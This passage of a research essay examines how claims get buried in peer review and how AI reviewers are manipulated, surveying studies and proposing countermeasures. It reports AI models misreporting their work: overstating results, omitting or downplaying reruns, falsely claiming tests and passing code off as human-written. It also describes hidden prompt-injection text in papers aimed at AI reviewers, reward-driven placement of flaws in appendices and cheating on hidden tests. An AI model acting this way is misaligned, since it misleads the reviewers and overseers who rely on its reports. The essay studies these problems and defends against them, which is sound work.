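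According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), the weakness varies with the model, the length of the input and the task, and some models favour the beginning of an input while others favour the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the design of these models creates the bias before training begins, but leaves open whether specialised training could remove it.

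Solving a problem hidden among other text is also different from reviewing. He, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planting 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Models detected errors best near the end of a document, next best near the beginning and worst in the middle. Their F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. The errors also differed between positions, so those in some positions may have been harder to detect.

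He and colleagues also compared models with people. GPT-4o found more of the errors, 52% to 79% depending on the type, compared with 44% to 61% for people. But only 28% to 43% of GPT-4o's reports were correct, compared with 83% to 85% of people's, so anyone using it would have had to sort through many more false positives.

If AI reviewers show the same pattern on research papers, they would be more likely to notice a claim hidden in the last pages of an appendix than one in the middle of the file, which is often around the end of the main text and the start of the appendix. Human referees seldom criticise the last pages of an appendix, so they would be more likely to notice the claim in the middle.

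No published study appears to have tested AI or human reviewers by planting the same error in the main text of some copies of a paper and the appendix of others. The closest experiment with human reviewers is by Fregnan and colleagues, who moved bugs between the first and last files of a code change. Planting errors in papers this way would be fairly easy to test with AI reviewers, because a model can review both copies in separate sessions without remembering the first.

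To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% in the main text from one of 45% in the appendix, researchers would need roughly 170 errors in each place, about as many in total as Zubeldia and colleagues planted. They would also have to move the whole passage around each error, because reviewers might notice a lone sentence about data processing in the main text if it looked out of place.

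## Manuscripts written to influence AI reviewers

Unlike researchers who plant errors in papers, real authors gain from a good review, and some have begun to write for AI reviewers as well as for people. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers in Asia, North America and Europe had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, which people would not notice but a language model would read with the rest of the file.

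### Eighteen papers

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the web for typical phrases from these instructions and found 18 papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained an instruction to write a positive review, three an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The outline matches almost word for word a text that Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) had published seven months earlier in *Are We There Yet?* to show that such manipulation was possible. Most of the other instructions also followed a few templates, which Lin takes as a sign that authors were copying a trick rather than inventing their own.

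The same search found nothing on four preprint sites for other fields, and a search of Google Scholar found no cases in published papers. Eighteen is a minimum and a poor estimate of how common the practice was, because an author can delete the text before posting a paper publicly, and most submissions under review are never public.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the instruction as a trap for lazy reviewers who were using AI against the rules. Lin replies that a trap only has to expose AI use, for example by requesting a review of a different paper, whereas the instructions in all 18 papers would have helped their authors. Lin classifies the practice as a "questionable research practice", a less serious category than fabrication or plagiarism, partly because some authors may have copied the text naively.

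At first, journals and conferences had no common response to hidden instructions, and they disagreed on whether referees could use AI. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% prohibited it, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. In September 2025, Zhu and colleagues noted that many conferences and publishers did not explicitly treat hidden instructions as misconduct. Li and colleagues report that ICLR's 2026 policy does. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) report that most conferences now prohibit hidden instructions and reject, without review, papers that contain them.

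Lin also recommends automatic screening. Software can extract the text from a file, separately read the words visible in an image of each page, and flag any mismatch. Journals could also hide their own harmless instruction in a manuscript, so that any review written by AI carries a recognisable mark.

### Text that only the AI reviewer reads

An author who hides an instruction for an AI reviewer needs the reviewer to read it, unlike an author who buries a claim and hopes the reviewer will miss it. Reading more closely therefore doesn't protect an AI reviewer. Even a careful human referee can't find the instruction on the page, because the author puts it where people can't see it.

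The instruction isn't a buried claim, because it doesn't describe the research. It can work even if the AI reviewer notices the problem with the exclusion rule on page 27 of the invented tutoring paper, as long as the reviewer leaves that problem out of the review.

Hidden instructions should be easier to deter than buried claims, because authors have few innocent explanations for white text addressed to a language model, and software can screen every submission for it.

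### Do hidden instructions raise scores?

In the first large test of manuscripts written to influence AI reviewers, Ye and colleagues added hidden text to papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and had GPT-4o review them. A separate model, trained on real reviews, estimated the rating that each review implied. The hidden text raised the average rating from 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. With two other reviewing systems, the average rose from 3.4 to 6.3 and from 5.8 to 7.3. In a simulation, replacing 5% of a conference's human reviews with manipulated AI reviews pushed 12% of the top papers out of the top 30%.

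*Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues) tested three models on 400 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS and found a much smaller effect. Hidden text raised the average score by about 0.3 points with GPT-4o mini and 0.4 to 0.45 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but made no significant difference with Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini detected the instruction in one paper and gave that paper a score of 1 as a penalty. When the researchers told the models to recommend rejection, only GPT-4o mini still gave significantly higher scores to papers with hidden text.

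Li and colleagues ran a broader and more recent test, with 12 models and 898 papers. They used a font that displays harmless words to people while software extracts different ones. The table covers only papers that a model had rated below 8 before the researchers added the instruction. Each range shows the lowest and highest results across three conferences.

| Model | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more | Fewer negative remarks |
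|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26–96% | 26–94% | 21–36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% | 31–50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% | 38–41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7–13% | 0–5% | 30–34% |

The hidden text had little effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The few increases in the scores they gave may be due to chance, since a model can score the same paper differently on a second reading. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, was still easy to manipulate, although Bonifazi and colleagues had found no effect on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models therefore aren't always safer, though the two studies don't show that Gemini models became more vulnerable, because they hid different text in different ways.

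A model that resists one instruction may still follow another. Zhu and colleagues found that general instructions to be positive had only minor effects on GPT-5-mini's reviews, but instructions aimed at one part of the review, such as the rating or the list of weaknesses, had substantial effects. A small average change can also include large changes for individual papers. When Teo and colleagues repeated the 2024 test on several reviewing systems, their own had the smallest average change in score, but the changes had a standard deviation of about two points, so some papers' scores must have changed a lot.

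### Changes that anyone can see

Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. Yang and colleagues built a system that revises a paper, has an AI reviewer assess the result, and uses the criticisms to plan the next revision, repeating this for up to eight rounds. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods, but not change data, tables, figures or equations. The researchers tested it on recent unpublished papers, with three models as reviewers.

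Average scores rose by 1.47 points out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. About 75% of papers gained at least one point. The feedback mattered, because a single rewrite added only about 0.3 points in a smaller comparison. Revisions that changed how a paper described its contribution or its relation to earlier work succeeded more often than revisions that tidied tables or smoothed prose. Scores also rose with models that the system had not used for feedback, but by an average of 0.88 points compared with 1.42.

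Some of these revisions changed more than presentation, although the paper's subtitle calls them "presentation-only". Three people compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which, and judged that only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for similarity, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. The system could also delete admissions of weakness. Some of the gain therefore came from stronger claims or missing qualifications, which a good reviewer should have challenged.

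In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) allowed much smaller changes. A model repeatedly paraphrased only the abstract, learning from the scores an AI reviewer gave earlier versions. Under ICLR's criteria, the original papers averaged 4.2 out of 10. The average was 4.6 with ordinary paraphrases and between 5.2 and 6.4 with the optimised ones. Three doctoral students judged that the optimised abstracts kept the original meaning about as well as ordinary paraphrases did.

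Part of that gain may be luck, because Kaneko kept the highest-scoring of more than 250 versions. Scores from a model that took no part in the selection give a fairer estimate. Across five conferences with different scoring scales, the original papers averaged 2.7. The selected versions averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the model that helped choose them, but only 3.2 to 3.8 with other models. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are all old models now. The search took about 2,000 reviews per paper. Paraphrasing the abstract again before review removed part of the effect.

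The best evidence on recent models concerns confident writing. For Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 ICLR papers in a confident style and again in a cautious one, with instructions to keep the content the same. Six models then reviewed both versions, and all six preferred the confident one:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average scores |
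|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 and 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 and 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 and 4.5 |

The remaining papers received equal scores. Small differences in score can still decide whether a paper is accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version.

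But most authors would gain little by sounding more confident, because the models mainly penalised heavy hedging. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "suggests", per 1,000 words. The confident versions contained 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions differed far more from normal writing. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and one open model scored the confident versions significantly above the originals.

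This penalty could still encourage authors to bury claims. If qualifications in the main text lower a paper's score, an author has a reason to move them to an appendix. Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed all appendices before review, so they did not test this.

These visible changes break no conference rule and look like ordinary revision. So although Lin could count hidden instructions, nobody can count the authors who make visible changes to influence an AI reviewer.

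### Higher scores and unnoticed flaws

An AI reviewer can give a paper a higher score without missing any of its flaws. If it gives the tutoring paper 7 out of 10 but lists the exclusion rule among its weaknesses, an editor who reads the review can still act on that weakness. Most of these studies mainly measured scores, and where they also looked at criticisms, one often changed without the other.

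In Li and colleagues' test, hidden instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 92% of the lower-scoring papers from ICLR 2023, but reduced the number of negative remarks in its reviews for only 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed its scores, yet made fewer negative remarks about roughly 40% of papers. This drop may be ordinary variation, because the researchers don't report how often the number of negative remarks falls when a model reviews an unaltered paper twice. Kaneko found almost no relation between how much a paraphrased abstract raised the score and how much more positive the written review became. An editor might notice the mismatch by comparing the score with the text.

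Revising the presentation increased the reviewer's praise more reliably than it softened the criticism. After 86% of the rounds run by Yang and colleagues, the reviewer described the paper's strengths more favourably than in its original review. Its criticisms became milder in 68% of rounds and harsher in the other 32%. They also became harsher in about one in six of the rounds that raised the score.

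Ye and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that hidden text can keep criticisms out of an AI review. GPT-4o's reviews covered 18.6% of the points that human referees had made about the same papers, but only 5.1% when the papers contained hidden text. The hidden text specified which weaknesses to list, so GPT-4o may have detected the other problems and left them out. Either way, an editor who reads only the review would not learn of them.

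Revising the visible text had a similar effect for one paper that Yang and colleagues examined closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the original version 3 out of 10 and listed six weaknesses. It gave the revised version 6, dropped three of the weaknesses and softened the other three, although the experiments hadn't changed. One dropped criticism was that the paper lacked an analysis of computing cost. The revision had added some discussion of that, so dropping the criticism may have been justified. The researchers chose this paper as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often criticisms disappear.

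### Steering with disclosed limitations

The revised paper also received two new criticisms, both matching minor limitations that the system had added to the discussion. Authors might deliberately disclose harmless weaknesses so that an AI reviewer repeats them instead of looking for serious ones, and could prepare replies to those criticisms in advance.

Ye and colleagues had raised this possibility in 2024. They measured how much reviews of 500 papers overlapped with the limitations each paper listed. GPT-4o's reviews matched those limitations 4.5 times as consistently as human reviews did. Three open models also repeated them more than people did. All of these models are now old, and the single case from Yang and colleagues is weak evidence about newer ones.

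The comparison doesn't show that disclosure hides other flaws. The researchers didn't add or remove any limitations. Honest authors usually disclose real problems, and a reviewer may be right to mention them. Human referees may repeat these problems less often only because the authors have already admitted them.

Luippold's auditors did worst when a client had directed them to accounts that turned out to be clean, which suggests that a harmless disclosure could draw attention away from a serious flaw. But Zubeldia and colleagues found no measurable sign that severe errors stopped AI reviewers from reporting a paper's other errors. To test for such a distraction directly, researchers could take two copies of the tutoring paper, both with the exclusion rule on page 27, add a harmless limitation to the discussion section of only one, and count how many reviews of each copy mention the rule.

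## Could an AI model exploit the attention of its own reviewers?

Human authors have already used hidden text and reworded abstracts to get better reviews from AI. AI models can now be authors too. They write code, run experiments and report on what they did, and a person or an AI reviewer reads the report before relying on the work. To bury a claim in such a report, a model would need knowledge of what its reviewer will neglect, the ability to write long work whose flaws the reviewer misses, and an incentive to use both.

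### Predicting what a reviewer will examine

Some information about what reviewers skip is public. A model can learn from ICLR's guidelines that referees may skip appendices, and a model with web access could find out that the Stanford reviewer stops after 15 pages. Predicting a particular review is harder. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to list the passages a given referee will comment on, then compare the list with the actual review. Little such research seems to exist, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence.

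In one experiment, two AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of a different unpublished machine-learning paper, and had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write a conference paper on it. While working, each agent could get reviews from outside AI reviewing tools and from a second agent that saw only the finished document. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

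The agents had already raised many of the experts' objections in their own reviews. One expert complained that the personality traits in an experiment "appear hand-picked", and the agent had also called them hand-picked in its last self-review. The other expert objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. In its self-review, the agent had made much the same point about its "six hand-designed statistics".

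Kirgis and colleagues matched eight of the experts' criticisms to self-review comments in this way. They don't report how many of the other predictions in the self-reviews were wrong, so we can't calculate a success rate. The papers were also poor enough that many reviewers might have raised the same objections.

The self-reviews were worse at judging which objections mattered. They listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. An author who wants to bury a claim also needs to know which real weaknesses the reviewer will not raise, and a good list of likely criticisms doesn't provide that.

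A model that can consult its reviewer before submitting can revise until the criticism stops, so it has less need to predict what the reviewer will criticize. The agents in this experiment went through many rounds of review and mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

### Writing flawed work that wins approval

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI agent could get invented research past AI reviewers. The agent used GPT-5 to write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. It made up the results and used one or more tactics to make them look convincing, such as claiming very large improvements or choosing flattering comparisons. Three older OpenAI models reviewed the papers, and Jiang and colleagues averaged their scores.

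They set two acceptance thresholds using real conference papers. The stricter one aimed to match the conference's own acceptance rate of about 32%. Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed it, depending on the method of persuasion, so the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions. Up to 82% passed the looser one.

The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and recommended acceptance anyway. Of the three, o3 flagged integrity concerns most often, in roughly a quarter to half of the papers, depending on the method. It still gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of those papers. In a separate test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication as well as write a review. The reviewers raised more concerns, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold. An automatic system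 that used only the scores would have ignored those concerns.

The experiment shows that a model could fool these reviewers with presentation, but it doesn't test whether a model could exploit where claims are placed in a paper. The agent had no information about its reviewers and received no feedback from them. One method did put detailed statistics mainly in the supplement, but the purpose was to make the paper look rigorous, not to hide anything. The agent was also following instructions to fabricate, so its behaviour doesn't show what a model would do unprompted.

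Experts were harder to satisfy in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, although the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone. Both reviewers had spent months on the same question, unlike most ordinary referees. The agents also had limited control over the layout of a long document, and burying a claim well takes more planning than they showed. Both agents let their papers run onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and one put no figures in the main text.

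### What approval rewards

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and developers then train the first model to score well with the second. If the raters miss a flaw, they reward the answer that contains it.

Suppose a model gets a disappointing result from a study and can write it up in three ways. It can report the result plainly, which reviewers approve half the time. Or it can make a stronger claim that depends on a flaw, and put the flaw in either the main text or the appendix. Reviewers catch the flaw 60% of the time in the main text and 10% of the time in the appendix, and approve the report whenever they miss it. The model starts by writing equal numbers of each kind of report. After every round, the developer trains it to imitate the approved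 reports, so each kind's share grows or shrinks according to how often reviewers approve it.

| Kind of report | Approved | Share at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 50% | 33% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| Flaw in main text | 40% | 33% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| Flaw in appendix | 90% | 33% | 50% | 66% | 79% |

After three rounds, almost four in five reports have a flaw in the appendix. This doesn't require the model to have any information about what reviewers read or any goal of misleading them. The flaws are not strictly buried claims, because no author put them in the appendix to avoid scrutiny, but they do just as much harm to a reviewer who relies on the reports.

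The outcome depends on how well reviewers check the appendix and how good the model's plain reports are. If reviewers also caught 60% of the flaws in the appendix, plain reports would make up 49% of the total after three rounds, and each kind of flawed report about 25%. If the model's plain reports were good enough for reviewers to approve 95% of them, they would be the most common kind after three rounds even if reviewers checked the appendix poorly. Training on approval therefore favours hidden flaws most strongly on tasks that the model cannot do well.

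In real training, developers combine many kinds of reward, and some, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't depend on a reader. Training can also reinforce a habit only if the model sometimes shows it by chance, so reviewers couldn't reward a model for putting flaws in appendices if it never did so.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human evaluators. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

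Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. The evaluators became much more likely to approve wrong ones:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
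| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programs are the closest parallel to burying a claim. Evaluators in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the evaluators' tests, which the model had never seen, because the errors appeared only in cases the evaluators didn't think to check.

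The trained model also wrote less readable programs, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. They spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Wen and colleagues did not look at where in an answer the errors appeared, and their models were small even for 2024. But the experiment supports the mechanism in the worked example. Nobody told the models to mislead anyone, and the reward came from ordinary human preferences or a reasonable imitation of how people check code.

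### Recent models and their graders

Newer evidence suggests that models increasingly consider how someone will score their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that signs of "grader awareness", or reasoning about being graded, increased during training, and that the model did not always express this reasoning in words. When researchers suppressed this awareness inside Mythos 5, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Grader awareness was lower in ordinary use than in training.

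A model that writes differently for a grader can do part of what burying a claim requires, but it would also need information about which pages the grader skips.

Some models also try to score well without doing the task. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. This exploited an automatic scoring system rather than a reader's inattention. METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

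Reviewers' preferences can create an incentive to leave things out. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers rated papers that carried different statements about the use of AI. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference, but every reviewer gave lower ratings when the statement said an AI was the author. Three reviewers also penalised a statement that an AI agent had done research for the paper. One of them lowered its expected rating for 144 of 150 papers, by an average of 0.44 points. A research model trained on ratings like these would score higher by not mentioning its own role.

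### Overclaiming, omission and placement

A misleading report can claim too much, leave something out, or bury it where the reader is unlikely to notice. Recent tests of AI research provide clear examples of the first two.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique didn't help.

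Both models nevertheless reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a method has no effect, so its runs still average 50, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, and a reader who sees only that score would think the method had added 1.5 points.

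According to Owen and Bye, the models' transcripts show that both recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. What the two models then told their readers differed:

| Kind of misreporting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Overclaiming | Both presented inflated results and exaggerated how new their methods were |
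| Omission | Sol did not mention the reruns |
| Possible placement | Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of its measures |

The models exaggerated the novelty of their work partly through emphasis. They described their mechanisms at length, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the method from the published paper, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention that method in its report, although it had searched the code it was given for the method's name.

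Of these cases, Fable 5's passing mention of the reruns is the closest to a buried claim. The information was material and unfavourable, and it wasn't prominent. But a buried claim must also be deliberate, and Fable 5's reason for mentioning the reruns only briefly isn't known. It might have considered them unimportant, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

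Anthropic's system card describes other false or unsupported reports by Mythos 5. In two cases the model overclaimed, once by saying it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't, and once by reporting that a software release was healthy without checking enough. In a third case it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. That is more worrying as evidence of a model using what it knows about the review process, but the model made a false statement about who wrote the code rather than hiding a flaw where reviewers rarely look.

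None of these studies shows a model putting a claim somewhere because reviewers rarely look there. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of the agents they tested and found no sign that the agents had concealed or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. This is evidence against a general tendency to hide things. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of eleven of the researchers' collaborators had predicted that the agent would select favourable results. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

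Even these agents gave too much weight to the most favourable review. The Stanford reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, while the other outside tools and the self-reviews were much more critical. Both agents cited the Stanford recommendation in their final reports. One expert also found an agent's paper so dense and heavily hedged that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. That could count as obscuring under the accounting boards' definition, which ignores motive.

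Researchers could test placement directly by giving a model a finished study with one damaging detail, such as the exclusion rule in the invented tutoring paper, and asking it to write the paper and its appendix. They would tell the model in half of the trials that the reviewer reads everything, and in the other half that the reviewer reads only the main text. An honest author who knows the reviewer will skip the appendix has more reason to put the rule in the main text. A model that moved it to the appendix instead would show the intent that is missing from all the cases above.

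### The case against

AI reviewers may leave a model with fewer places to hide a claim. Ghosh and colleagues found that recent models draw much of their criticism from appendices, so a developer who used them as graders would not reproduce the gap between 60% and 10% in the worked example. But the gap might appear elsewhere, because these reviewers almost never criticise a paper's opening pages. Training on their approval could therefore favour inflated claims about novelty and importance. Both models in Epoch AI's test oversold their novelty, but they may have learned this from human authors, who also do it in their papers.

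Reviewers are also getting better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on research that evaluates public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, working through Codex, found 99% in tests with a single error. The cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

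If graders caught 99% of flaws wherever they were, a flawed report would be approved only once in a hundred tries, and training would strongly favour plain reports. But developers would have to use such graders during training, and the graders would have to recognise the problem as an error. They might pass the tutoring paper's exclusion rule, because the sentence on page 27 is true.

Developers can also reward a model for being correct instead of for looking correct. When Wen and colleagues did this, the model's answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. Correctness is easy to reward when a program has thorough tests or a question has a known answer, but much harder in open-ended research, where nobody has answers to check against.

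Another approach, the prover-verifier game, trains a model to write solutions clear enough for a weaker model to check, which should make errors harder to disguise. But the weaker model would need to check the whole document. If it read only the main argument, training would again favour placing flaws in the appendix.

Models seem to have become more honest in at least one kind of reporting, summaries of their own code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to Anthropic's system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time in a test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even at the lower rate, a model that writes thousands of summaries can still produce many misleading ones, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models inevitably hide more.

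Many false reports may also be mistakes. A model that loses track of a long task can report a planned test as completed. Kirgis and colleagues saw their agents acknowledge explicit rules early on and ignore them later, and the agents' reviewers were too lenient about work that experts firmly rejected. Errors from poor memory or judgment should appear in prominent and obscure places alike, and should sometimes make the work look worse than it is. A model exploiting its reviewers' attention would instead concentrate unfavourable facts where those reviewers look least.

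## Review methods that find buried claims

Burying a claim works only if reviewers skip the passage or fail to connect it with the main result. Reviewers can make both failures less likely by tracing claims to their support, checking some sections at random, comparing distant passages, and combining human and AI review. Journals, conferences and companies can also change their rules so that authors have fewer places to hide claims. A reviewer who finds a badly placed claim still needs other evidence to show that the author hid it on purpose.

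### Tracing claims to their support

A reviewer who traces claims starts from the conclusion and works backwards:

1. List the claims that the conclusion depends on.
2. Write down what must be true for each claim to hold.
3. Find the evidence for each of these conditions, wherever it is in the document, and note the page.
4. Mark each claim as supported, wrong or unresolved, and ask the author about the unresolved ones.

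The main claim in the invented tutoring paper is that tutored pupils scored 12% higher. One condition for this claim is that the comparison covers all 400 pupils in the trial. The main text doesn't include this information, so the reviewer checks the description of data processing and finds the exclusion rule on page 27. A reviewer who skipped step 2 might accept the chart in the main text as support and stop there.

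*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar procedure. It extracts each claim with its page number, marks the ones central to the paper, and looks for evidence in the paper, its code and earlier publications. In a test on 300 papers, it labelled 6.8% of flawed or doubtful claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex with the same instructions. But it also confirmed slightly fewer sound claims (77.6% compared with 81.7%).

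One of the papers described a program that generates 3D city scenes from text. The paper credited a language-model component with most of the scenes' quality, but its own results showed that removing a texture component reduced quality more than three times as much as removing the language-model component. When FactReview ran the code with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", the program passed the same description to the renderer both times.

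Tracing also seems to help human reviewers. In a study of 36 papers, students with reviewing experience found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes when they worked alone. With FactReview's report, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes. The comparison may favour FactReview because the list of known problems was based on claims its own software proposed, although people checked and expanded the list.

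The model calls cost about $3.20 per paper. The average rose to $14.40 for papers where the system also completed an experiment. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of the 28 papers with code, but produced valid evidence about a claim for only eight.

The main weakness of tracing is the choice of which claims to trace. Sixty of the papers contained 7,300 claims, or about 122 each, so a referee with 96 minutes would have 47 seconds per claim. Zubeldia and colleagues found that software has the same difficulty when they examined the errors their system, Skepthical, had reported in astrophysics papers. Its citation checker had found only 11 of the 21 citation errors, and other parts of the system had found the rest. The checker missed those mainly because it had never selected the relevant statement.

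### Checking sections at random

Tracing leads reviewers to sections connected with the main claims, and experience leads them to sections where errors are common. An author can predict both. Random checks cover the remaining sections:

1. The editor numbers the sections of the paper and its supplement.
2. The referee checks the riskiest sections as usual.
3. The editor draws a few of the remaining sections by lot, after the author has submitted the paper.
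4. The referee reads those closely and asks whether anything in them would change a main claim.

In *Structuring supplemental materials in support of reproducibility*, Greenbaum, Rozowsky and colleagues (2017) similarly proposed that when supplements are too long to review in full, editors ask referees, at random, to review samples in detail. They didn't test the idea. Auditors have more experience with unpredictable checks. McKee (2006), in *Increase your fraud auditing effectiveness by being unpredictable!*, lists 17 ways to add them to an audit.

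Small samples miss a lot. Suppose a document has 30 sections and a close reading always reveals a flaw. If one section is flawed, a referee who checks six at random misses it with probability 24/30, or 80%. If three sections are flawed, the chance of missing all of them is

(24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.50

| Sections checked, out of 30 | Chance of missing one flawed section | Chance of missing all three flawed sections |
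|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 72% |
| 6 | 80% | 50% |
| 12 | 60% | 20% |
| 18 | 40% | 5% |

An editor can catch more flaws with the same effort by coordinating the referees. If three referees each pick six of a paper's 30 sections at random, the chance that they all miss a single flawed section is 0.8³, or 51%. If the editor divides 18 different sections among them, the chance falls to 40%.

When the total number of checks is fixed, checking risky sections leaves fewer checks for random sampling. A referee who uses four of six checks on the riskiest sections has two left for random picks from the other 26, so each of those has only about an 8% chance of being checked. This split may still be the better policy if most flaws are honest mistakes.

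Random checks are more effective against authors who bury claims repeatedly, but only if somebody keeps a record of what referees find. If each paper has one buried claim, the referee checks six of 30 sections at random, and checking the section with the claim reveals it 70% of the time, the author has an 86% chance of escaping detection on one paper but only a 22% chance (0.86¹⁰) of escaping on all ten of ten papers.

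Checking randomly chosen sections works best when the referee has already listed the paper's main claims. Otherwise, a referee who happens to pick the section with the buried claim may not see how it relates to the main result.

### Comparing distant passages in one pass

Reviewers can find some buried claims only by comparing passages. In one task from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, an agent receives 700 memos containing 2,500 statements and has to find the 15 memos that contradict the others. For example, one memo says that Ms Lee teaches a certain algebra course, a second says that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third says that the course's teacher teaches on Friday at 2 p.m. An agent can do this efficiently by reading everything once, recording the statements in a table, and comparing the entries. An agent that searches for evidence about one suspicious claim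 at a time rereads the same memos and can miss contradictions that depend on several of them.

A reviewer of the tutoring paper could record each statement's subject, content and page in a table. The entries for "pupils included" would be 400 pupils on page 1 and, on page 27, only those who attended at least half the sessions.

Sorting the statements by subject keeps the work manageable. A paper with 120 statements has 7,140 possible pairs. If the statements fall into 12 subjects with ten each, only 540 pairs share a subject. However, two related statements can end up under different headings, for example if the reviewer files the exclusion rule under "software".

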